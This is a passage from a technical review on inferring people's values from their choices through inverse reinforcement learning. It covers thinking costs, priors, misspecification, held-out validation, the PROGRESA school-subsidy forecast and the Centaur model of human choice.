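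Laidlaw and Dragan hoped that their more accurate predictions would lead to more accurate rewards, and the same distinction applies to their work. In their model, a person settles on a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and sticks to it, so a commuter who takes a slower route four days running will probably take it on the fifth. The ordinary Boltzmann model misses this, partly because the comparison holds the reward fixed. An analyst who could revise the reward could also make the Boltzmann model predict the slower route, by inferring that the commuter likes it.

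The two models would then lead to different conclusions about values. A commuter might prefer the slower route by 1 point or the faster route by 1 point. With β = 1, a single trip on the slower route favours the first possibility by 2.7 to 1, and four independent trips favour it by 55 to 1. But if the commuter chose once and then repeated the choice out of habit, the four trips count as one and the odds stay at 2.7 to 1. Counting them once would be wrong if the commuter chose the route afresh each morning for the view.

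### Small errors that can matter a great deal

Other theoretical work is less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a human model still let an analyst identify the best plan. An analyst using the Boltzmann model can do so if the person takes every action at least some of the time and the best one most often, whatever the probabilities of the other actions.

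Thinking costs can easily break this rule, as they do when Ana is tired and keeps a contract she would rather replace. The rule is stricter if the analyst wants the inferred reward to rank every plan correctly, not just identify the best one, because the Boltzmann model can then be wrong only about β.

Skalse and Abate also found that a wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong best plan. They presumed that a small error would do little harm, but later proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this isn't guaranteed. They measured how much two reward functions differ with a distance that is 0 if they rank all plans the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 between the true reward function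 and the inferred one.

For example, suppose the student who can revise today for an exam tomorrow values revising at −1 and the exam at +3. The analyst thinks her discount factor is 0.90, but it is 0.89. Subtracting 450 from the reward for revising and adding 500 to the reward for the exam leaves the analyst's predictions unchanged, because 0.90 × 500 = 450, so the analyst cannot rule out the altered rewards. But at her true discount factor, the same changes lower the value of revising and then taking the exam from 1.67 to −3.33, which implies that she should not revise. If the error in the discount factor were smaller, larger changes to the rewards would cause the same problem.

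Mistakes about the consequences of actions have a similar effect. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, two reward functions are equivalent on slippery ground, where people often slide diagonally, but call for opposite movements on firm ground. An analyst who watches someone on firm ground but believes it is slippery cannot tell the two apart.

These proofs concern the worst case, which can involve unlikely rewards, such as a student valuing revision at −451 points and exams at 503. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove such cases, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction. For example, if only one step in a task carries any reward, an error in the discount factor does not change which plan is best.

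### How the verdicts fit together

The simulations by Chan and colleagues seem to contradict the result about discount factors. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often still worked better than using the Boltzmann model. They also simulated two related kinds of short-sighted people: some looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, and others discounted the future too heavily. Mistaking either group for the other still gave better results than assuming that they were merely noisy.

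The studies differ in what they allow the reward to be and in what they count as an error.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | One unknown number in each experiment | Almost any reward for any step | A short list, such as 64 candidates |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between rewards | Difference in how rewards rank plans | Probability given to the true reward |
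| Cases considered | Average for the bound and experiments | Worst case | Average |
| Parameters of the human model | Chosen before inferring the reward | Chosen before inferring the reward | Chosen before inferring the reward |

In Chan and colleagues' random test worlds, only three of the ten situations carried a reward, and each reward had four possible values, giving 64 candidates. None resembled the altered rewards in the exam example. Hong and colleagues' grid worlds had only one unknown reward, so they offered even less scope for such alterations. A wrong discount factor could therefore cause only limited errors in the inferred reward in either study.

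The measure of error also matters. If an analyst assumes a β that is half the true value, all the inferred rewards come out twice as large. Hong and colleagues would count this as a large error, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, would count it as none, because the ranking of plans is the same. If the true reward for an action is 0.01 and the analyst infers −0.01, the squared distance is tiny, but the analyst has the person's preference backwards. Skalse and Abate make this objection to Hong and colleagues' measure, and also object to the assumption of a unique reward and the lack of any account of when log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged all three limitations.

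A roughly correct human model is probably good enough in many cases if there are only a few possible rewards and the true one is among them. A flexible reward function removes this protection against errors in the human model. But a restrictive one can hide an error, as the straight-line assumption did in the travel example.

The last row of the table matters most for thinking costs. Analysts who add a thinking cost usually fit the human model's parameters and the rewards to the same choices. None of these studies did that, so their results describe what happens when an analyst takes a better or worse human model from another source.

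Chan and colleagues also give a reason to want an accurate model of people's limits. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, they measured how much an analyst who knew the driver's planning horizon could learn about the reward. On a scale where 1.39 means certainty, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead scored 0.70, and watching one who planned seven steps ahead scored almost zero. The driver with the longer horizon merged between two cars whatever the reward, while the one with the shorter horizon swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so its behavior revealed how much speed mattered.

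### Later work and a way to use the guarantee

Research from 2025 and 2026 has refined these results but has not closed the gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes errors that arise when people do not decide as the model assumes from errors that arise when the equations are not flexible enough to represent the behaviour or its value. The paper's guarantees cover estimation errors within the assumed decision model. If people decide differently, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not match theirs.

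*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. If a reward close to the true one would explain a person's behaviour, using the inferred reward in a new setting adds only the person's own shortfall to the usual estimation error. This is reassuring for small lapses, but it helps less with thinking costs, which can make a person act as though their values were quite different, as weariness does with Ana.

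The guarantee becomes more useful if the analyst can estimate thinking costs from tasks where the rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that estimate parts of a human model this way, including one that estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. In such a task, the analyst can measure the model's fit at the true reward, which is the quantity in Hong and colleagues' bound. The analyst can then fix the thinking cost before inferring unknown values, so that the effects of those values aren't mistaken for thinking costs. This works only if thinking is as costly in the new task as in the old one. For example, a person who easily plans a route in a laboratory game may find comparing insurance contracts exhausting.

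## Setting priors on costs and values

An analyst who has measured a thinking cost in one task can rarely be sure that it is the same in another. A *prior* expresses this partial knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible values of a parameter, chosen before looking at the choices. In the formula for inverse planning, P(R) is the prior on the reward function. A cost-augmented model also needs a prior on the thinking cost.

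### Pooling people together

Analysts often base the prior for one person on other people. A *hierarchical model* treats each person's cost as a draw from a population distribution, which the analyst estimates from everyone at once. Suppose one person's choices, taken alone, suggest a thinking cost of 4 with a standard error of 2, and that costs in the population have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. That gives 0.25 for the person's own choices and 1 for the population:

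(0.25 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 1.6

This pull towards the population mean is called *shrinkage*. It makes sense here because a true cost of 4 would be three standard deviations above the mean, so most of the excess is probably noise. If the person had made many more choices, reducing the standard error to 0.5, the estimate would be 3.4.

Shrinkage makes individual estimates less noisy and reduces overfitting. Spektor and Kellen (2018) note in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* that it helps most when the model is identifiable and the experiment is informative, but each person provides little data.

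The hierarchical model does not correct a misattribution that affects everyone. If 100 travellers have no thinking cost, like the one in world A, the model that assumes a straight-line dislike of travel still estimates a thinking cost of about 2 for each of them on the two-hour trip. If the standard error for one traveller is 2, the true cost of 0 is only about one standard error from that estimate. But the average over 100 travellers has a standard error of 0.2, so the true cost is about ten standard errors away. The hierarchical model then pulls every traveller's estimate towards 2, which makes the analyst more confident in the wrong cost.

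Pooling can also hide real differences between people. In the calculation above, a person's own choices get a fifth of the weight, so two people whose separate estimates differ by 2 end up 0.4 apart. In *Hypotheses About the Relationship of Cognition With Psychopathology Should be Tested*, Moutoussis, Hopkins and Dolan (2018) warn that noise-reducing techniques may not help researchers who want to relate a model's parameters to psychiatric symptoms. They recommend building the hypothesized relationship into the prior. For example, an analyst who suspects that anxious people find planning more tiring could give anxious and calm participants separate population means.

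### When the prior decides the answer

From Ana's 27 searches in 100, the analyst can infer only that the cheaper contract's reward minus the thinking cost is −1. Suppose the analyst's prior for the reward has a mean of 0, the prior for the cost has a mean of m, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Because the cost must equal the reward plus 1, the cost prior implies a second estimate of the reward, centred on m − 1. The two estimates have the same standard deviation, so the inferred reward is their average, (m − 1)/2.

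| Centre of the cost prior | Inferred reward | Inferred cost | 95 percent range of the reward | Chance that the reward is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.9 to 0.9 | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.4 to 1.4 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.4 to 2.4 | 92% |

Every row predicts 27 searches in 100, so a longer record of the same kind would not narrow the ranges. A hierarchical model has the same problem with population averages. The choices of a thousand people determine their average reward minus their average cost, and the priors on those two averages determine how the model separates them.

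There is no neutral prior to fall back on. A model without thinking costs is equivalent to a prior that is certain the cost is zero, and it gives a reward of −1. A flat prior, which treats every cost as equally plausible, may look more open-minded. But then some cost can reconcile any reward with Ana's behaviour, so the analyst's opinion of the reward stays exactly where it started. (If the cost can't be negative, her choices rule out rewards below −1 and tell the analyst nothing else.)

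The practical rule is to repeat the analysis with every cost prior a well-informed person might defend, and to report how far the inferred values move. In Ana's case, moving the prior's centre from 0 to 3 changes the inferred reward from −0.5 to 1, and an assistant deciding whether to switch her contract would decide differently at 1 than at −0.5. If the recommendation is the same under all these priors, nobody needs to settle which one is right.

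The analyst should also report the reward and the cost as a joint range, not as one best estimate or two separate ranges. With the cost prior centred on 3, the separate 95 percent ranges are −0.4 to 2.4 for the reward and 0.6 to 3.4 for the cost. The plausible pairs all lie on a line, from a reward of −0.4 with a cost of 0.6 to a reward of 2.4 with a cost of 3.4. A reader who saw only the separate ranges might pair a reward of −0.4 with a cost of 3.4, which predicts only 2 searches in 100.

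### Correction terms for an imperfect model

Statisticians who fit computer models to physical systems have studied a very similar problem. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, uses the example of a simple machine that turns effort into work. In the ideal model, work equals β times effort, where β is the machine's efficiency (not the noise parameter of the Boltzmann model). The true value of β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share of the work as effort x increases, so the real output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

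Fitting the ideal model to efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave an efficiency of 0.562 ± 0.029 with 11 observations and 0.571 ± 0.012 with 91. With unlimited data it would give 0.565. More data therefore made the analyst more certain of a wrong answer. The estimate also depended on the range of efforts observed, and efforts between 2 and 6 gave about 0.53.

The usual remedy is to add a correction term δ(x), a smooth curve of unknown shape that stands for the gap between the model and reality:

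observed work = βx + δ(x) + noise

Adding this term made predictions accurate within the observed range of efforts, and more data improved them further. The range of plausible efficiencies widened but still excluded 0.65, and more data did not improve it. For any efficiency the analyst proposes, some curve compensates exactly.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this machine and found that they could recover the true efficiency only with a realistic prior on the correction. The prior O'Hagan describes draws on what an engineer would know about friction. Under this prior, the correction is zero at zero effort, starts out flat, and then becomes increasingly negative.

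A thinking cost is also a correction term, for the gap between what a person's values recommend and what the person does. We might assume beforehand that a decision requiring no thought has no thinking cost, that the cost is never negative, and that it rises with difficulty. These assumptions may not be enough to recover the person's values. The machine's efficiency is its output per unit of effort when effort is close to zero, where friction disappears. But every two-hour trip in the traveller's record may have needed planning, so we can't assume that any of them was free of thinking costs. Similar assumptions left his dislike of a two-hour journey anywhere between 1 and 4.

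Another response is to change the quantity being estimated. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) explains that, with a correction term, even the parameter value being estimated depends on the analyst's assumptions about the correction's shape. It describes Tuo and Wu's proposal to estimate instead the value that minimizes the squared gap between the model and reality. This makes the answer unique, but for the machine it is 0.565 if efforts are spread evenly from 0.1 to 4. For the traveller it is a dislike of 1.8 per hour, the figure from the model without thinking costs. Such an answer is acceptable for what O'Hagan calls a tuning parameter, which only has to make the model fit, but not for a person's values, where the true number matters.

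### Borrowing a prior from earlier participants

An earlier experiment is an obvious source of prior information. The analyst fits the model to that experiment's participants and uses the distribution of their estimated parameters as an *empirical prior* for new participants. The psychologist Samuel Gershman recommended this in 2016 for models of how people learn from rewards, and Spektor and Kellen tested this approach with simulated participants whose true parameters they knew.

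The first test used a task in which people make 100 choices between options with unknown chances of paying out. The models had two to four parameters, including a learning rate and the noise parameter β. Empirical priors improved some estimates and worsened others. Averaged over the conditions, the estimates explained 5 to 48 percent of the variation in the true parameters.

One reason, Spektor and Kellen suggest, is that if the model cannot separate its parameters, the estimates from the earlier experiment are unreliable, and so is a prior based on them. The other is that Gershman's method gives each parameter a separate prior, which limits how far each one can vary but not how a change in one can make up for a change in another. The danger is greater for thinking costs, because if researchers counted dislike as a thinking cost in the earlier experiment, the prior would carry that mistake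 into the next one.

In the second test, they applied a fuller Bayesian method, which allowed for relationships between parameters, to choices about gambles. When the prior was the same distribution they had drawn the simulated participants from, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true values only 57 to 66 percent of the time. The figure was 31 to 46 percent with a prior from a different group of participants, and 78 to 85 percent with a flat prior.

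This result needs some caution because the numerical approximation probably also failed. With the right model and prior, 95 percent intervals from an exact calculation would contain the true value 95 percent of the time on average. The output still looked normal and contained no warning.

Changing the experiment helped more reliably. In the learning task, telling participants what the rejected option would have paid raised the share of variation captured for β from 52 to 64 percent, without extra trials. Doubling the number of trials raised it to 62 percent. Spektor and Kellen conclude that researchers should put more effort into informative experiments than into statistical fixes afterwards.

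### Learning how people plan

A better source for a cost prior is a task in which the analyst already knows the rewards, like those described earlier. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates β this way. In a calibration phase, researchers tell a person which reward function to pursue, then find the β that best explains the person's responses.

The same approach could supply a prior for Ana's thinking cost. Suppose she compares contracts for an invented household, where a cheaper contract is worth exactly 2 points to her, and again searches 27 times in 100. Her thinking cost in that task is 3. The more the analyst trusts this figure for her own contracts, the narrower the prior should be. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the inferred reward of her own cheaper contract is 1.6. With a standard deviation of 1 it is 1, and with 2 it is 0.4.

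Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner instead of one or two parameters. They wanted a method that would work even if nobody knew what kinds of mistakes a person makes. Since an unrestricted planner can explain any behaviour with any reward function, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried adding one of two further assumptions:

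- Algorithm 1 assumes that the analyst knows the rewards in some tasks. It trains a neural network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks, freezes the network, and then searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks.
- Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and finds the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour on that basis. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

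The near-optimal start in Algorithm 2 works like a prior, because training begins there and tends to settle on a solution nearby.

The network was a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate a standard planning method by repeatedly passing the value of each location to its neighbours. Each task was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of people. One planned optimally. Two discounted the future hyperbolically. Of these, one gave in to small rewards along the way, and the other foresaw the temptation and took a detour to avoid it. The fourth planned only a few steps ahead. The fifth overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and the sixth underestimated it. Each kind also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

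Every algorithm received 8,000 examples of behaviour. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The researchers then planned the best route according to the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. The averages were:

| Method | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% | 67% |
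| Network trained to follow a Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1, known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner did better on average than using the same network with either fixed assumption, but the network was a poor planner. For the person who planned optimally, the exact planner earned 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9 percent for Algorithm 1 and 86.2 percent for Algorithm 2. The appendix lists 86.2 percent for a variant that trains the network and the rewards in turn, and 88.5 percent for training them together. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planner's error outweighed the gain from learning people's biases.

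That conclusion holds better for the people without noise than for the noisy ones. The exact planner earned only 8.7 percent for a person who was merely noisy, because it treated random moves as deliberate. Shah and colleagues did not report results for an exact planner that allowed for noise, and such a planner might have beaten every method in the table.

The short-sighted people most resemble people with thinking costs, and learning the planner helped only modestly for them. Without noise, Algorithm 1 earned 81 percent and Algorithm 2 earned 83 percent, the same as assuming optimal behaviour with the same network. With noise, the two algorithms earned 96 and 92 percent, compared with 91 percent for the Boltzmann assumption. The measure is also lenient, because an algorithm that finds the best square on the grid can score well even if it gets the other rewards wrong.

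The last row of the table shows what can happen without prior information. After inferring the rewards, Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the same person's moves. For the optimal person, the version without the near-optimal start predicted 72 percent of moves, more than any other method, yet its inferred rewards earned about 3 percent of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26 percent of moves, but its inferred rewards earned 98 percent of the maximum. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult. The version without the near-optimal start also predicted moves best for each of the other 11 people. Its score for recovering rewards was the same for all 12, which suggests that its inferred rewards had little to do with the person being observed.

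### Work since 2019

Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make their approach more practical, and such planners now exist. The network Shah and colleagues used made 10 planning passes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, built one with 5,000 layers that can solve 100-by-100 mazes. A network like this should remove much of the planning error, but it would not remove the need for prior information.

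Other researchers have used the compromise that Shah and colleagues recommended, a planner with a fixed structure and a few adjustable biases. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and estimated those tendencies from the drivers' routes. The estimates were good for ice and cones but poor for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers paid attention to one almost regardless of their bias, so it was hard to estimate that bias from their routes. For a bias like that, the estimate would depend mainly on the prior. Banerjee and colleagues did not infer rewards and biases together, and left that to future work.

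Kim and colleagues infer both rewards and planning depth, using restrictions that act as a prior. All planning depths share one reward function, and the possible depths are limited to a short list, such as 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for crossing the road. The method learns the rewards while giving every depth equal weight, then estimates which depth a person uses in each situation. In simulations of the crossing task, it ranked simulated people well by how much their planning depth changed near a vehicle, with a correlation of 0.90 between true and estimated rankings. But these simulations kept the learned policy for each depth fixed, so they did not test whether the method can separate rewards from planning limits.

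Prior knowledge can also enter through the noise parameter, β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. It lets β vary with the context, so that choices likely to reflect a bias get less weight. This protects the inferred reward only if the analyst correctly identifies the biases. If people really prefer longer answers and the analyst treats that preference as a bias, the method will discount evidence of something they value.

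## Choosing which data to hold out

Analysts who can't settle a question with priors often use *held-out validation*. They fit a model to part of the data, fix its parameters, and score its predictions on the rest. The usual score is the average negative log probability the model assigns to people's choices. Some researchers instead report accuracy, the share of choices that the model ranked as most likely.

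Held-out validation is good at exposing overfitting. Whether it exposes anything else depends on which data the analyst holds out.

### Four kinds of new data

In the earlier travel example, the traveller's choices show a penalty of 4 for a two-hour trip. In world A, the whole penalty is dislike of the journey, and in world B, half of it is a thinking cost. The table gives the chance that he takes each of three new trips and the predictions of the two models fitted to his record.

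| New choice | World A | World B | Cost-augmented model | Model without costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour trip of quality 3, which he plans himself | 27% | 27% | 27% | 35% |
| Three-hour trip of quality 7, which he plans himself | 12% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Two-hour trip of quality 3, which a helper plans | 27% | 73% | 73% | 35% |

The weakest test is a random split, in which the analyst sets aside some of the recorded trips at random. It rules out overfitting but can't detect misattribution, because these trips are like the one in the first row and the cost-augmented model predicts all of them perfectly in both worlds. The analyst would therefore prefer that model even in world A, where it gets the traveler's dislike of long journeys badly wrong.

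A random split also becomes less informative as the data grow. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, point out that two large random samples from one experiment have almost the same averages. A model that fits the first sample better will almost certainly predict the second better too, so the held-out score adds little information beyond the original fit.

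Holding out whole people is a somewhat stronger test than holding out some of each person's choices. If one person's choices appear in both parts of the data, a model can score well by learning that person's habits, such as a fondness for Lisbon. To predict people it hasn't seen, it has to learn something that people share. But if everyone in the sample lives in world A, the cost-augmented model predicts new travellers as well as the old ones and makes the same mistake about all of them.

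New environments test whether the model's assumptions hold outside the range of the original data. In world A, the cost-augmented model fails badly on the three-hour trip. The analyst then knows that something is wrong, but not whether to correct the estimate of the dislike or of the thinking cost, since either change would repair the fit.

Accurate predictions in a new environment can also be misleading. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls in their grids, the method that best predicted people's moves recovered their rewards least accurately.

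The strongest test uses situations in which costs and values lead to different choices, such as when a helper plans the trip. If the helper really removes the thinking cost, people in the two worlds choose differently, and the analyst can't fix a failed prediction by adjusting that cost. In world A, the model without costs then predicts better than the one with them, which is the opposite of the random split's result.

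### Latent inference budgets

Most tests of cost-augmented models use the weaker splits. For example, Kim and colleagues measured the benefit of limited look-ahead on held-out rounds of the same two tasks. Jacob and colleagues went further than most in one respect by testing one kind of model on three very different tasks.

They call it a *latent inference budget model*. A budget is the number of steps for which a person runs some planning procedure before acting. At each decision, person i draws a budget b from a distribution with parameters ηᵢ, plans for b steps, and chooses according to the result. Everyone has the same reward function, R, with parameters θ. The analyst looks for the rewards and budget distributions that maximize

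Σ log Σ_b p(b | ηᵢ) · π(a | s; R_θ, b)

The outer sum runs over all the recorded actions. The inner sum averages over budgets, because the analyst never sees how long anyone planned. Suppose a person plans one step ahead half the time and five steps ahead the other half. If an action has a probability of 0.2 after one step of planning and 0.8 after five, the model gives it a probability of 0.5.

Trying every possible budget would normally be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A single run to the largest budget therefore also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

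The formula measures only predictive fit, so a different reward function that also gave the action a probability of 0.5 at both budgets would score equally well on that action. Other actions may rule that function out, but the method includes no separate check of the rewards.

The table shows how accurately the model predicted held-out data. In the colour game and in chess, the researchers estimated a separate budget distribution for each group of players or games.

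| Task | What the model predicts | Fixed amount of thinking | Rival model with an adjustable parameter | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Next move | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game, grouped by players' skill | Colour the speaker means | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker means | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, grouped by players' rating | Next move | 43.64% | 43.77% | 44.17% |

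**Mazes.** Each maze had five exits with different rewards. Five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, used a rule of thumb to judge the places they could reach, and moved towards the more promising ones. The budget model used the same search procedure and rule of thumb, but had to infer the rewards and each agent's search budget. It predicted 44 percent of moves, compared with 20 percent for the Boltzmann model, and recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's noise parameter barely differed between the agents.

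It is less clear how well the model recovered the rewards. The paper's paragraph headed "Predicting rewards" reports results about budgets. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. If so, the model estimated the limits on thinking almost perfectly but still got the agents' values wrong enough to affect its predictions.

Randomness in the simulated agents' choices is another possible explanation, since even a model with the correct rewards would have mispredicted some moves. The researchers had set the five true rewards, so comparing them directly with the inferred rewards would have settled the question.

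In the colour game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. The data covers 46,994 rounds between real people. A speaker who thinks only about literal meaning might call a colour purple, while one who notices that another of the three is also purple might call it blue. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning about the other player.

The models predicted about equally well but gave different accounts of the players, so held-out accuracy gave almost no help in choosing between those accounts. With games grouped by skill, the budget model classed the weakest players as entirely literal and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal and strategic. With games grouped by difficulty, it included strategic speakers only in the hardest games. This second account is sensible, but it predicted slightly worse than a model in which everyone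 is literal.

This task also comes closest to testing whether a model can recover what a person wants. The experimenters told each speaker which colour to describe, so they knew the speaker's goal in every round. Modelling the limits on thinking improved the inference of that goal by 0.1 percentage points in one comparison and worsened it by 0.8 percentage points in the other. However, the goal was assigned, and it was usually obvious from the speaker's words.

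For chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines before moving. The rival model adjusts how much the search relies on the player's first instincts. The budget model's advantage of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about 48 of the 12,040 test moves.

The inferred budgets were more informative than the accuracy. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as we would expect if they measured thinking. But the researchers had already learned the value of each position from about 6 million other moves and kept those values fixed while estimating the budgets. They also assumed that every player wanted to win. The chess results are therefore evidence that the budgets measure thinking, but they don't show whether the method can infer budgets and values together.

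### Predicting behaviour under new conditions

Busemeyer and Wang propose a stronger test than a random split, the *generalization criterion*. The analyst divides the experimental conditions, rather than the trials, into two sets. She fits each model to the first set and checks that the parameter estimates are precise. Before looking at the data from the second set, she checks that the models make different predictions about it. Then she compares those predictions with what people did, without refitting the models.

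The researchers tried this on simulated choices between risky actions. The simulated people found two actions harder to compare when the payoffs varied more, and they valued each extra dollar a little less than the one before. The researchers fitted three models to 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, then predicted choices in 12 conditions with large payoffs. The table shows how much worse each model did than the true model. The first column of scores includes a penalty for extra parameters.

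| Model | Allows for varying payoffs | Value of money | Small and medium payoffs | Large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1 parameter | No | Curved | 841 | 6,420 |
| Complex, 6 parameters | No | Curved, with gains and losses separate | 45 | 74,216 |
| Principled, 2 parameters | Yes | Straight line | 177 | 272 |

The complex model performed best on the original conditions but very poorly on the new ones. It had no term for the variability of payoffs, so it could fit the effect of variability only by distorting its estimates of how people value money and weigh probabilities. Those distortions did not carry over to large payoffs.

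The generalization criterion picked the principled model, which best predicted new conditions. That model was right about how people compare actions, but its reward function was still wrong, because it assumed that every dollar is worth the same to people.

The criterion also assumes that the parameters stay the same in the new conditions, which is often doubtful for thinking costs. Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues (2008) relied on this assumption in *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method*. They fitted eight learning models to each person's choices in one gambling task, then used the same parameters to predict that person's choices in another.

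Economists have a similar reason to test models under new conditions. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, found that black-box algorithms predict better than economic models within a domain but generalize less well to new domains.

### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

Some of the best real-world evidence comes from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the programme or serve as a comparison group. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) fitted a model of parents' decisions using only families who had not received a subsidy, then used it to predict what the subsidized families would do. The published version is *Assessing the Impact of a School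 Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).

The model can predict the effect of a subsidy that nobody in its data received because older children could work for wages. A family that sends a child to school gives up that wage. In a much simplified version of the model, the log-odds of sending a child to school are

v − c + m(s − w)

Here v is the value the parents place on schooling, c is any thinking cost of arranging it, w is the wage the child could earn, s is the subsidy, and m is the weight the parents give to money. Without subsidies, parents' choices at different wages show how strongly they respond to money, which gives m. If a child could earn 100 pesos, a subsidy of 60 should have the same effect as a fall in the wage to 40.

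This assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages. Todd and Wolpin describe another research group's model that drops this assumption, but that model has to be fitted to data from subsidized families.

The model's predicted attendance for subsidized children aged 12 to 15 was off by 0.5 percentage points for girls and 0.8 for boys. The model predicted that the subsidy would raise girls' attendance by 10.1 points in the villages chosen for the programme. Estimates from the experiment ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of calculation.

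The model was less accurate for boys. It predicted about the same effect as for girls, but the experiment found a smaller one, usually too small to distinguish from zero. An analyst who checked only the level of attendance would have missed this error. The model also overpredicted attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, although the experiment measured the effect on this group imprecisely.

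Todd and Wolpin wanted such a demanding test because researchers often revise a model until it fits the data they have, which makes a good fit to those data weak evidence. Testing the model on later data does not always help. In an earlier study of young men's careers, Keane and Wolpin fitted a model to ages 16 to 26 and forecast the men's occupations at later ages. Occupations change steadily with age, and many models can reproduce a steady trend. Even so, the forecasts discredited a version of the model in which the men ignored the future.

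The schooling model has no thinking costs and assumes that couples plan optimally until the wife is 59, yet it predicted the girls' response well. This is good evidence that the model captured how parents trade schooling against money, but it does not show that thinking costs were absent, because in the simplified formula the effect of a subsidy depends on v and c only through their difference.

Suppose that difference, v − c, is 1 and the child's wage lowers the log-odds by 1, so that half of such families send the child to school. A subsidy that matches the wage would raise the share to 73 percent, whether v = 1 and c = 0 or v = 3 and c = 2. If families instead got a social worker who handled all the arrangements, the share would stay at 50 percent in the first case and rise to 88 percent in the second. A successful forecast therefore supports only the parts of a model that the change in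 conditions tests.

### Predicting choices without inferring values

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in words, and Centaur learned to predict what each person did next without inferring their values.

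Their tests used several of the splits described above. The scores in the table are average negative log probabilities, so lower is better.

| Held-out data | Centaur | Language model without the extra training | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, where similar tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
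| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For new people, a score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the person's actual choice, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models. But like plain imitation, Centaur has no reward function, so it doesn't recover people's values.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always choose the option labelled J. If Centaur was following instructions, it should have obeyed the order, but it still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. Given only the earlier choices,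 it beat them on two. It did best with the full text, however, so it was using some of the other information.

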